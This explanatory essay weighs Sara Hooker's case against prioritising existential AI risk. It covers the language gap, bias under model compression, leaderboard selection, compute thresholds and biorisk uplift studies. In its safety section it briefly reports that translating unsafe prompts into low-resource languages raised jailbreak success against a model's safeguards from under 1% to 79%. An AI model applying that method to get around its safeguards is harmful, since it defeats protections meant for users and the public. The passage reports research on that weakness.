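# Sara Hooker's case against putting speculative existential risk first in AI policy

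## What has Sara Hooker said about existential risk and AI policy?

Sara Hooker is a machine-learning researcher who runs Adaption Labs, an AI company in San Francisco. Since 2023 she has argued that the debate on AI policy gives too much attention to existential risk, the risk that AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. She wants more of that attention to go to present harms, the damage that AI systems already in use do to people, such as biased outputs or poor service in most of the world's languages. She objects to how much attention long-term risk gets and to the evidence for it, but she has never said that the risk is zero, and she thinks it good that some people study it.

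Hooker grew up in Mozambique, Eswatini, Kenya and Liberia, and went to a middle school in Mozambique that taught only in Portuguese, according to Fortune (2025). She had planned to become an economist, VentureBeat reported, until a job as an analyst in the San Francisco Bay Area drew her to machine learning. She then spent five years as a researcher at Google Brain, which Google later merged into DeepMind. In 2022 she joined Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses and governments, to lead its non-profit research lab, Cohere For AI. Her best-known project there was Aya, in which about 3,000 researchers from 119 countries built language models for dozens of languages that the leading models handled badly. She stayed through September 2025, according to BetaKit's *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup*, then started Adaption Labs with Sudip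 Roy, a former Cohere colleague. In February 2026 the company announced $50 million in seed funding (Kahn 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*).

### The statement she did not sign

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. More than 350 people signed, according to Goudarzi (2023). Two months earlier, over 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training their most powerful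 systems for six months.

The sentence mentions only extinction, which is narrower than existential risk because people could lose control of their future and still survive. It gives no probability or date and proposes no measures. The accompanying press release also calls it crucial to address the harms people already feel from AI, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, asked governments to address the future danger as well as the immediate ones. So the center did not ask anyone to choose between the two. If the statement did draw attention away from present harms, it was because of how journalists and lawmakers took it up.

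Hooker explained her refusal four weeks later, on 26 June 2023, at The Logic Summit, a conference in Toronto. Part of her reason was that the statement was so short. Brownell (2023), in *Cohere for AI head urges ‘a more serious discussion’ on AI risk*, quotes her as saying that anyone could "relay an entire statement in a panel". She wanted researchers to get better at explaining AI's present risks and promise to policymakers. Otherwise, she said, the result would be "one-paragraph statements" read out on stages around the world, which was not the policymaking anyone needed.

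This is an objection to the form of the warning. A legislator cannot do much with a sentence that describes no mechanism and recommends no rule. But the sentence was probably kept short so that philosophers, climate scientists and the heads of rival companies could all agree to it. Its brevity makes it a poor policy brief but doesn't affect whether it is true. Brownell counts Hooker among the AI leaders who think there is too much focus on apocalypse. Another speaker on that panel, Shelby Austin of the Toronto company Arteria AI, made the more dismissive remark about "evil robots with red eyes".

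The description of TWIML AI's October 2023 podcast *Multilingual LLMs and the Values Divide in AI with Sara Hooker* mentions the need for "grounded conversations" about the risks of AI models.

### Proportion and threat models

Hooker gave the fullest account of her position in July 2024, in an essay and an hour-long interview. The essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), is mostly a critique of compute thresholds, which are legal cut-offs that give developers extra duties once they use more than a set amount of computing to train a model. It opens, though, by arguing that to govern a risk well, a society has to estimate how large it is and where it comes from, and then agree on a proportionate response. Medieval Europe failed to make that estimate during the Black Death because nobody knew that rats helped to carry the disease. In 1666, Londoners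 knew that their city could burn, but the authorities still hesitated when it did. Londoners knew of the danger because the city had burned several times before, so the example gives less support for acting early on AI than it may seem to.

She then divides the harms of AI into known ones, such as disinformation, bias, toxic text and false statements made up by models, and "unknown risks", which include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. She writes that part of the difficulty is "how to allocate limited resources" between present harms and possible future ones. She therefore asks governments to name the future risks they fear and disclose where the money and staff go, so that citizens can have a say in the spending and scientists can check whether a measure would work. She also asks for humility about forecasts. She thanks Bengio, who had signed the extinction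 statement, and others for comments on drafts, and writes that she looks for the strongest counterarguments to her own views.

In Carnegie Council's interview *Responsible AI & the Ethical Trade-offs of Large Models, with Sara Hooker* (2024), published on 31 July, Hooker said it is good that some people worry about existential risk and that they do important work. Her "main concern" was that the subject had "dominated the conversation" and that "maybe" too many resources were going to it. She compared it with the study of earthquakes, a very important field that employs fewer people than core biology or medicine. Society should have "coverage for all risks", she said, but it had "really overfit certain types of risks". In machine learning, a model overfits when it follows its training examples so closely that it does badly on anything else. Her point was that public debate had similarly focused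 too closely on a few dangers.

The earthquake comparison makes her position clear, but it does not show that the present balance of attention is wrong. Seismologists have long records of how often earthquakes strike and how many people they kill, so a government can roughly estimate how many seismologists it needs. Nobody has such records for an AI catastrophe. Earthquakes also leave survivors who rebuild, while extinction would leave none. The comparison still supports the modest principle that a subject can deserve serious study without deserving most of the attention. Few people on any side would deny that, and it leaves open how much attention is too much.

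Elsewhere in the interview, Hooker named Hinton as a researcher with a strong concern about long-term risk. She said that others, herself included, ask "What is the probability that we should attach to it?" and which of the potential problems to emphasize. She gave no probability herself. She asks instead for a threat model, a step-by-step account of who could cause a harm, by what means, and what stands in the way. She gave biorisk, the danger that someone uses AI to help cause an outbreak, as an example of a fear that goes further than its threat model supports. She found it "much more convincing" that current models do "very clear harm every day", through lack of representation, lack of access and misinformation.

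Hooker called the momentum behind AI policy good on the whole, though messy, and wanted to widen it beyond large models to the place of algorithms in society generally. She remarked that climate researchers have documented their case exhaustively for decades without ever getting the access to policymakers that AI researchers now have. She was most enthusiastic about staffing. Governments have long struggled to hire technical people, and she thought the new AI safety institutes, public bodies that test and study advanced models, gave them a real opportunity to do so. "They shouldn't lose that chance," she said. The essay also describes a severe shortage of AI expertise in government.

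### Has her view moved since?

There is little on record from 2025 and 2026. On 29 May 2025 Hooker gave the keynote at a University of Toronto conference, again on whether computing power is a sound basis for governing risk. According to The Varsity's *Is bigger better?* (2025), she ended by saying that AI risks are "hard to predict, especially in the future", and that policy should rest on scientific evidence and be open about which risks it addresses. She had made both points in her 2024 essay, which opens with the same remark about prediction as an epigraph, credited to the physicist Niels Bohr.

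Hooker's February 2026 interview with Kahn is about cheaper models that keep learning after training, and existential risk does not come up. AI Engineer's 2026 speaker page, *Sara Hooker*, does not mention it either, and lists her interest as how computing infrastructure, language and geography determine who can build advanced AI. According to the World Economic Forum's *Sara Hooker*, she sits on a council on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, but membership alone does not show her views.

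On this evidence, her view has not changed, but her emphasis has. In 2023 she was unhappy with the tone of the public debate, and by 2025 she was mainly asking how governments choose and justify their priorities. Her direct remarks about existential risk all date from 2023 and 2024 and concern the models of those years, so they are not judgments of the systems of late 2026.

### The argument in premises

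Hooker has never set her case out as a formal argument. Put together from the essay and the interview, it runs roughly as follows.

1. The money, technical staff and political attention available for dealing with AI's harms are limited. Hooker states this in the essay.
2. Long-term risks have no agreed probability. She states this in the interview, in the form of a question, and the essay's doubts about forecasting support it.
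3. People can already observe the harms of deployed models. She states this in both.
4. Existential risk takes up a very large share of the attention, and perhaps of the resources. She states this in the interview, with a "maybe" on resources and without figures.
5. Present harms would get a good part of whatever existential risk gave up. She does not state this, and the argument needs it.
6. A harm to which nobody can attach a probability should get a smaller share than harms that people can observe. She does not state this either, although the earthquake comparison leans on something like it.

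Conclusion: the present allocation is wrong, and more should go to present harms.

Few would dispute that resources are limited, and the shortage of staff gives the point some force. An engineer in a small government office who spends a month testing a model for biorisk can't use that month to test it for bias. The claim about existential risk's share of those resources is weaker. "Dominated the conversation" describes only how much people talk about a topic, and a topic can fill newspapers and conference panels while getting little money. Showing that existential risk also takes a large share of resources would require counting budgets, posts or pages of legislation, which Hooker does not do. The distraction argument depends mainly on whether existential risk takes attention away from present harms. That is also an empirical question, and safety-focused researchers answer it differently.

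The argument depends mostly on the sixth premise. One common way to set priorities is to multiply the size of a harm by its probability, then ask how much of the result an extra dollar or researcher could prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in ten and another puts it at one in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 800 million deaths on the first estimate and 80,000 on the second. If nobody can say which estimate is nearer the truth, this calculation gives a government no reason to spend either less or more on the risk. Not knowing the probability justifies giving the risk a small share of resources only if one adds a rule about how to treat ignorance.

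Her insistence on threat models can be read as that rule. A risk would get more resources as people became able to describe the steps that lead to it, and until then it would get enough to keep some researchers looking. That is a sensible way for a small office to handle a long list of risks, but it favours familiar kinds of harm, because a new kind has no cases to learn from until the first one happens. Hendrycks pressed this point in the press release, saying that the public had given no thought to pandemics before COVID-19. His example only partly supports the point, since epidemiologists had centuries of pandemics to study before 2020. AI takeover has no comparable record, so the two sides disagree about what to do without one.

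### Aidan Gomez and the question of commercial interest

Hooker's colleague Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, made a similar argument in June 2023, when he told the *Financial Times* that spending all our time debating extinction was "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space" (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*). He named risks he considered real: networks of fake accounts that flood social media with one opinion until it looks like consensus, and chatbots that give medical advice without a doctor's oversight. He also told The Logic that attention to real harms could be "washed out by concerns informed by science fiction". Gomez goes further than Hooker, because he called a takeover by a superintelligent machine exceptionally improbable, whereas she asks what the odds are and says that nobody has a good answer.

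Hooker and Gomez both had a stake in the outcome. Cohere sells language models to companies, and in 2023 its backers included the software firm Oracle and the chipmaker Nvidia. Talk of extinction leads to proposals such as the six-month pause, which Gomez attacked and which would have hurt a business like Cohere. Hooker's present company depends on the idea that small, adaptable models can rival very large ones, so she gains if customers and regulators stop judging models by size. One of her interviews about compute thresholds, Metacast's *Sara Hooker* (2024), came out of a partnership between the podcast and Cohere. The podcast's makers disclosed this and said nobody had told them what to say.

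An interest like this is a good reason to check an argument, because people tend to notice evidence that suits them and leave out awkward numbers. The parts of Hooker's argument that most need checking are her claim that existential risk gets too many resources, which she doesn't quantify, and whatever she says about the size of models. The interest does not make any of her premises false, because budgets are limited and a model can serve Swahili speakers badly regardless of who benefits from saying so.

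The suspicion also applies to the other side, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement while selling the technology it warned about. If a commercial interest were enough to refute a position, it would refute both. The motive also doesn't fit Hooker's history especially well. Kahn traces her reputation as a critic of scale to her years at Google. *The Hardware Lottery*, her paper arguing that ideas in AI often win because they suit the available chips, dates from 2020, two years before she joined Cohere. It is at least as likely that her opinions shaped the company she founded as the reverse. However, her remarks on existential risk do date from her time at Cohere, so the chronology doesn't rule out a commercial motive for those.

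## Which present harms does she want addressed, and how well are they measured?

Hooker's argument depends on harms that people can already observe. She has worked most on the language gap, meaning that language models work better and more safely in a few languages, mainly English, than in the rest. In the 2024 Carnegie Council interview, she said that models served only English and Chinese well, and that a model trained only on American text probably serves English speakers in Kenya or India badly too. Her other examples are bias, misinformation and the concentration of AI research in a few companies and places. The evidence is strongest for the language gap and weakest for misinformation.

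### The language gap

*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), which Hooker co-wrote, traces the gap to scarce data, tokenization and English-centred tuning. A language model learns by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, and most languages have little text online. Tokenization cuts text into the units a model processes. Developers usually pick units that occur often in the training text, so a common English word may be a single unit while an Amharic word breaks into many. The Amharic sentence then costs more to process and uses up more of the limited amount of text a model can handle at once. In tuning, the last stage, developers teach the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, mostly with English examples, and what the model learns carries over only partly to other languages.

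People speak more than 7,000 languages, according to a *Policy Primer* (2024) on the AI language gap from Hooker's lab, Cohere Labs. The primer warns that speakers of neglected languages will be left behind as models become part of economic life, and that models will spread North American views. It also argues that the gap makes every model less safe, because malicious users can switch to a language with weak safeguards. It asks governments to fund multilingual research and datasets. Schlaepfer (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, still counted the gap among subjects that get too little attention from policymakers.

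The lab responded with the Aya project, whose 2024 model covers 101 languages, under 2% of the world's total. Hooker told Fortune that the lab had "doubled the number of languages" that generative AI covered, but a model can cover a language without working well in it. Aya Vision, a later model that also handles images, supports 23 languages. The lab offered its Aya models free on WhatsApp because so many people in Africa already use WhatsApp.

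*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) measured translation quality by having 22 model configurations translate 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back into English. Another model compared each result with the original and deducted 1 point for slight awkwardness, 5 for a changed meaning and 25 for a critical error. A text passed if it scored at least 80. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a pass rate of 97% on chains of well-resourced languages and averaged 59% on the two low-resource chains. Its rate was 78.5% on the chain through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and 40% on the chain through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The next-best model averaged 32% on those two chains, and several scored close to zero.

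Chaining translations makes the gap look wider than it is for a single translation. Each text goes through five translations, and if each one independently succeeded nine times in ten, 59% of texts would pass. On the same rough assumption, a 97% pass rate means about one failure in 165 translations. One failure in ten is still far worse, and the failure rate for Quechua or Guarani alone is probably higher, since Spanish and Portuguese make up half of their chain. Skorobogat and colleagues also found that their scores closely matched ratings by ordinary users, but they checked this on six model variants and seven widely spoken languages, such as French and Chinese, so it is unknown whether the scores match what a Guarani speaker would think.

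The gap in translation quality between high-resource and low-resource languages is narrowing. *M-GATE* (2026), which scores translation from 0 to 1, found that the average for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 across successive model releases, and that the best recent models reach about 0.74. High-resource languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85 and have little room left to improve.

Some tests also make the gap look smaller than it is. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) gave 25 models the same reading test in English, in a human translation and in an AI translation. The models scored 98.8% in English, 94.1% on the human translation and 97.7% on the AI translation, probably because AI translations stay close to the English wording. A developer who translates an English test with AI can therefore report a gap of about one point when a human translation would show nearly five.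 *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) also cites earlier work in which results from the low-resource languages that researchers usually test overstated how well models do across the wider set.

Results on safety are more mixed. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach in which translating unsafe prompts into low-resource languages raised their success rate against a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. That model is now more than three years old, and *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* reports that one mitigation cut harmful outputs by 78% to 89%.

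A more recent test found a much smaller difference. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe how government AI safety institutes and similar offices jointly tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Human raters judged whether each answer was acceptable. Other languages generally scored slightly below English, within about 10% to 15% of it. On privacy, English did worse than the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. Results were weakest on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model answered these acceptably only about half the time. The results are only indicative, because they come from a single run per language on two models that newer ones have overtaken.

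Some languages have hardly any data for measuring these harms. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content for the African languages they studied, even though developers cite multilingual benchmarks as evidence that their models are safe for such users. Automated graders can't simply make up for this shortage, since in the joint exercise the AI grader disagreed with human raters on 15% of answers in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese.

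### Bias and the size of models

Hooker thinks people who build models can do something about bias, because they choose how large a model is, which patterns it has room to learn and where to constrain it, and those choices affect who its errors fall on. She told the Carnegie Council that early in her career it was common to hear that bias was in the data and that model builders could do nothing about it.

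In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond, and removed up to 99% of their weights, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. Developers compress models this way to run them on phones and other small devices. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the rate at which the classifier wrongly labelled men as blond rose by 49.5%, compared with 6.3% for women.

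Those percentages are relative to where each group started. The table sets the original error rates beside the rates that follow from the reported increases. ("Women" and "older" stand for the dataset's labels "not male" and "not young".)

| Error | Full model | 95% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men called blond | 0.93% | 1.39% |
| Non-blond women called blond | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond men missed | 62.65% | 67.9% |
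| Blond women missed | 19.09% | 26.8% |
| All errors, younger men | 2.28% | 2.46% |
| All errors, older men | 2.50% | 3.73% |

The 49.5% increase is less than half a percentage point in absolute terms, and women were still about three times as likely as men to be wrongly called blond. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The difference by age is clearer, with errors rising by about half for older men and 8% for younger men. So compression, a design choice, did change which groups the errors fell on, as Hooker argues. But the uncompressed model already failed to identify 63% of blond men as blond, compared with 14% of blond women. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images, and in this experiment that imbalance did more harm than compression.

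Hooker also describes a trade-off in which a larger model has room to learn rare patterns, so it tends to serve small groups and less common languages better, but it can also learn more toxic patterns. Her research supports the claimed benefit. In her 2025 lecture slides, *The changing space of optimization*, she concludes that about 90% of a network's weights go to memorizing very rare examples. She gave the Carnegie Council no figures for the increase in toxic patterns, saying only that it was something "we have noticed".

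The first half of the trade-off is awkward for Hooker, who favours small models, because a shrunken model gets worse at rare cases first. In the slides, she proposes creating extra training examples for the neglected cases instead of enlarging the model. She also reports that choosing training examples in a similar way cut toxicity by 40%, so developers may be able to reduce the other half of the problem too.

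### Misinformation

In the same interview, Hooker said misinformation worried her most at the time. She thinks a model that writes like a person is not a high risk by itself, but becomes one when social platforms spread its output and nobody can trace where it came from. One proposed remedy is watermarking, which hides a signal in a model's output to identify its source. She called such techniques "Band-Aid stickers". They might catch a teenager who fakes a photo of someone they know, but a large, well-organized campaign can easily remove or evade the mark.

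She also pointed out that people accept poor-quality falsehoods from sources they trust, and gave the example of phone calls telling voters that their polling place had moved, which needed no AI. That example weakens her case somewhat, because if deception depends mostly on trust and distribution, more fluent text adds less. She replied that AI makes it easier for more people to take part, which is plausible, but she gave no estimate of how many people AI-made falsehoods have deceived. Of the present harms she raises, this one is closest to the speculative risks that she thinks get too much attention.

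### Who gets to build and study AI

Hooker has written less about the concentration of power than about language. She mostly treats it as a question of who gets to do research, because she thinks whoever has the tools decides which questions get studied. She told the Carnegie Council that some countries were buying vast stocks of AI chips while others had no plan for computing, and that even in Europe only a few places had enough skilled people to build large models. Hooker (2026), in *Adaption Labs — Gradient-Free Continual Learning*, estimated that fewer than 5,000 people worldwide know how to train the most advanced models. Her company sells a way to automate that training, so it stands to benefit from the view that this expertise is scarce.

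*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence for part of this. It found that as industry pulled ahead in computing power, purely academic teams became less common in research that needs a lot of it, especially research on large general-purpose models. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker also blames the belief in scale for leading industry labs to stop publishing. Cohere For AI tried to help outside researchers, and by February 2025 it had awarded more than 150 grants across 20 countries. They were worth just over $200,000, or roughly $1,300 each, which buys very little computing.

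Hooker's most detailed evidence of an unfair advantage comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), of which she is the last-named author. The paper examines Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes feed a public leaderboard that investors and journalists follow. The paper draws on two million of these contests and finds that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

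Choosing the highest of several scores helps even when the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. One pair of identical copies can't establish the average gain, and the paper's simulations don't settle it, because the paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

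The companies also got unequal amounts of data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's user prompts, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received just under 30%. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

That is good evidence that some large firms had an unfair advantage on an influential leaderboard, but we can learn little from it about power over hardware, markets or governments. Cohere competed on the same leaderboard, as the paper discloses, so Cohere's researchers had a reason to look for unfairness there. However, anyone can check the arithmetic of picking the best score.

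### From a test score to an injury

Hooker says current models do clear harm every day, but these studies mostly count errors, such as failed translations, unsafe answers and wrong labels. To estimate how many people those errors injure, researchers would also need to know how many people rely on the model in a given language, how often they act on a wrong answer, and how often acting on it hurts them. A model with a high error rate in Quechua may injure almost nobody if Quechua speakers use it in Spanish or ignore it. They would still lose out by not having a useful tool in their own language, as others do. Measuring that loss would require comparing people who have a good model in their language with similar people who don't, which none of the studies above does.

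The performance gaps can be measured well enough to guide policy. A government can set a target for performance in Swahili and check a year later whether developers have met it, which it can't do for the probability of extinction. Injuries from AI translation errors could be measured too, for instance if hospitals recorded which mistakes came from AI translation and what happened to the patient.

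Medicine comes closest so far to measuring actual harm. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) cites a 2024 study of the instructions families receive when a child leaves hospital, in which ChatGPT and Google Translate made more clinically significant errors in Haitian Creole than in Spanish or Portuguese. The study did not record whether any child was harmed. The 2026 evaluation, which relied largely on automated scoring, found that newer models translated patient materials into low-resource languages, including Haitian Creole, as faithfully as into high-resource ones, so the gap in this use may have closed before anyone measured whether it harmed patients.

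## Do rules aimed at future AI risks rest on good evidence?

Hooker thinks governments have written rules for future AI risks without good evidence that the rules fit the risks. She argued this about compute thresholds in a July 2024 essay, and made a similar argument about biorisk in a paper she co-wrote later that year. She was largely right that the evidence was thin in 2024. Researchers have learned a good deal since then, and some of their findings on biorisk go against her view.

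### The case against compute thresholds

Compute thresholds measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (could harm society on a large scale) if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and required developers of models above it to report to the government and share their safety test results. President Trump has since revoked the order.

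When Hooker wrote, no model in use had reached the American threshold, and only a handful would exceed the European one. She calls such thresholds precautionary policy, meaning rules against a harm that people fear but have not yet observed. Neither government had explained why it chose its number. Meanwhile, some harms that grow with a model's size, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, already appear in models far below both thresholds.

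She also argues that nobody can predict well what a given amount of computing will produce. Developers rely on scaling laws, formulas fitted to past models, to forecast how accurately a larger model will predict the next word, but these formulas are much less reliable for particular abilities. Writing code has improved fairly smoothly with scale, while other skills have appeared suddenly or followed no clear curve, and many of the formulas are based on fewer than 100 models. Developers can also improve a finished model by teaching it to reason in steps or giving it a search tool, which adds little or nothing to its training FLOP.

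Hooker also points out a loophole in the American order, which set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A developer could avoid that threshold by keeping such data below half of the total. She also objects that a single threshold can put extra duties on models that cover many languages, because they need more computing, even though they narrow the language gap. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary of the essay for policymakers, adds that thresholds could draw safety staff away from near-term risks.

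### Falcon and Llama

Hooker's best-known example compares Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters (another word for weights), with Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion and performs better. She compares them by size, but a threshold counts FLOP. A common approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where tokens are the units that tokenization produces. Each token costs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. The developers reported about 3.5 trillion tokens for Falcon and 15 trillion for Llama 3. The table adds Llama-3 70B, a larger model that Meta trained on the same amount of text.

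| Model | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP | Share of the EU cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 19 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% |
| Llama-3 70B | 70 billion | 214 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |

Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B but used only about five times as much computing, because Meta's model was trained on far more text. Llama-3 8B still did better, which is good evidence that ranking models by FLOP can put them in the wrong order when different teams build them at different times.

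It is weaker evidence against the thresholds themselves. All three models fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, so the EU would have treated them alike. Within the Llama family, the model trained with more computing was better. To show that the threshold fails, Hooker would need to point to a dangerous model below it, or to so many harmless models above it that regulators would waste their time on them.

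### Thresholds as a first filter

Lennart Heim, whom Hooker thanks for comments on her drafts, replied within months in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). Heim and Koessler agree with much of her criticism, and they too call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They reason that compute loosely predicts a model's error, which loosely predicts its abilities, which in turn loosely predict its risk. But they disagree with her about the purpose of a compute threshold. They argue that it should only select the models that deserve a closer look, and that test results for those models should then determine what the developer has to do.

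Training compute is a suitable way to choose which models to test for dangerous abilities, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a cloud provider can check it. The tests are more accurate than compute as a measure of danger, but Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a threshold every start-up would have to pay for them, mostly for models that nobody expects to be dangerous. A threshold exempts most small companies, since a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024 and one of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million.

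Heim and Koessler also answer the complaint that thresholds don't address present harms. They want rules on uses such as hiring and education, whatever the model's size, because bias there depends on how people use the model. Hooker is right that the EU AI Act's compute cut-off does little about bias, but the Act covers these uses in separate chapters.

This reply is strong as long as dangerous models rarely fall below the line. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) explains how they could. A model can use more computing after training to work longer on each question, and Ord's rule of thumb is that every tenfold increase in this computing is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training computing. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual computing per question would then perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, because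 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It would perform like a model above both lines even though its training computing was well below them.

This has limits, because someone has to pay for the extra computing on every question and many techniques stop helping after a while. But Ord's argument weakens one piece of Heim and Koessler's advice, which was to count only the computing used in the first and largest stage of training because later stages usually added about 1%. Developers have since put much more computing into later training and into running the models. Ord also doubts that lawmakers can just add the computing used on each question to the total, because the law would then regulate how people use a model rather than the model itself.

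### A fixed line or a moving one

Hooker's complaint that thresholds cover almost nothing was out of date within a year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, report about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP by April 2025 and two above 10^26. They forecast 165 models above the lower threshold by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306, and 81 above the higher threshold. They fitted the forecast to models from 2017 to 2023, and not every model they count would fall under EU law. The upward trend is still hard to doubt, because the computing used in leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year. At that rate, models reach a threshold set at ten times the computing used for the largest model in about a year and a half.

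This supports Hooker's broader point that a fixed number goes out of date quickly. She proposes a moving threshold covering the top 5% to 10% of each year's models on an index that could combine computing, general performance and tests for whichever risks the government has named. She compares it to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of the median income and rises with wages. Regulators would have a predictable amount of work every year, and some models already in use would always get a closer look. Kumar and Manning's results suggest that the workload would be steadier. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

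A moving threshold has a weakness that Hooker doesn't discuss. It ranks models against each other, but danger depends on what each model can do. If every model released in a year could help with a serious cyberattack, only the top 10% would get scrutiny. A developer also couldn't know before training whether its model would qualify, because that would depend on test results and on what competitors released. Hooker's filter would be more accurate than Heim and Koessler's, but it would apply later. A regulator could use both, requiring a first report based on the amount of computing and then using an index to choose which models to examine fully.

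Lawmakers have so far mostly kept fixed compute thresholds and added other criteria. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that the EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations but also lets the Commission consider a model's parameters, training data and test results. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer's revenue doesn't measure how dangerous its models are, but it does indicate whether the developer can afford to comply.

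### What the 2024 review of biorisk found

Biorisk was one of the fears behind the thresholds, and Hooker had named it as an example of a worry that goes further than its threat model supports. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) examined that claim in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review with 13 authors, with Hooker listed last. They ran no experiments, but assessed the two most discussed ways AI might help an attacker, checking whether each threat model was sound and whether researchers had tested it properly.

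The first was that chatbots give people information. The review describes an attack as a long chain of steps, from intending harm through laboratory work to a release. Information helps mainly at the start. After that, an attacker needs equipment, materials and hands-on experience, which the review calls "formidable barriers". It cites an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access. Even very good instruction from a chatbot could therefore add little to the chance of an attack.

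The review found four studies of uplift, meaning how much better people do with AI than with other resources. The earliest had at most 12 students and no comparison group. RAND, a research institute, had 45 people plan an attack on paper, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with the internet alone. It found no significant difference between the groups. OpenAI also found no significant difference in a study of 100 people. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but did not publish its sample size. Peppin and colleagues count the last three studies as showing no significant increase, although Anthropic had not said whether its result was significant.

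The second route was specialized AI tools that predict or design biological molecules. The review judged that these tools made too many mistakes, had too little data to learn from and required too much expertise to help anyone except states and trained scientists. It concluded that AI-enabled biological harm was a future risk rather than an immediate one, but that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

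This was a fair summary of the few existing studies, but they could not support much confidence either way. In a study of a few dozen people, a real but moderate effect can easily fail to reach statistical significance. None of the four studies put anyone in a laboratory, so the claim that the laboratory was the main barrier rested on general knowledge of biology and on past weapons programmes. The review criticized others for drawing conclusions before the evidence supported them, but its own claim about the laboratory was also untested.

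### Newer tests of uplift

The first large laboratory test took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that stand in for the skills of concern. Half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with some safety filters switched off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

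That result fits the review's threat model, but it rests on counts of only four and five people. Those counts are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further, and were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The models of mid-2025 most likely gave a modest benefit.

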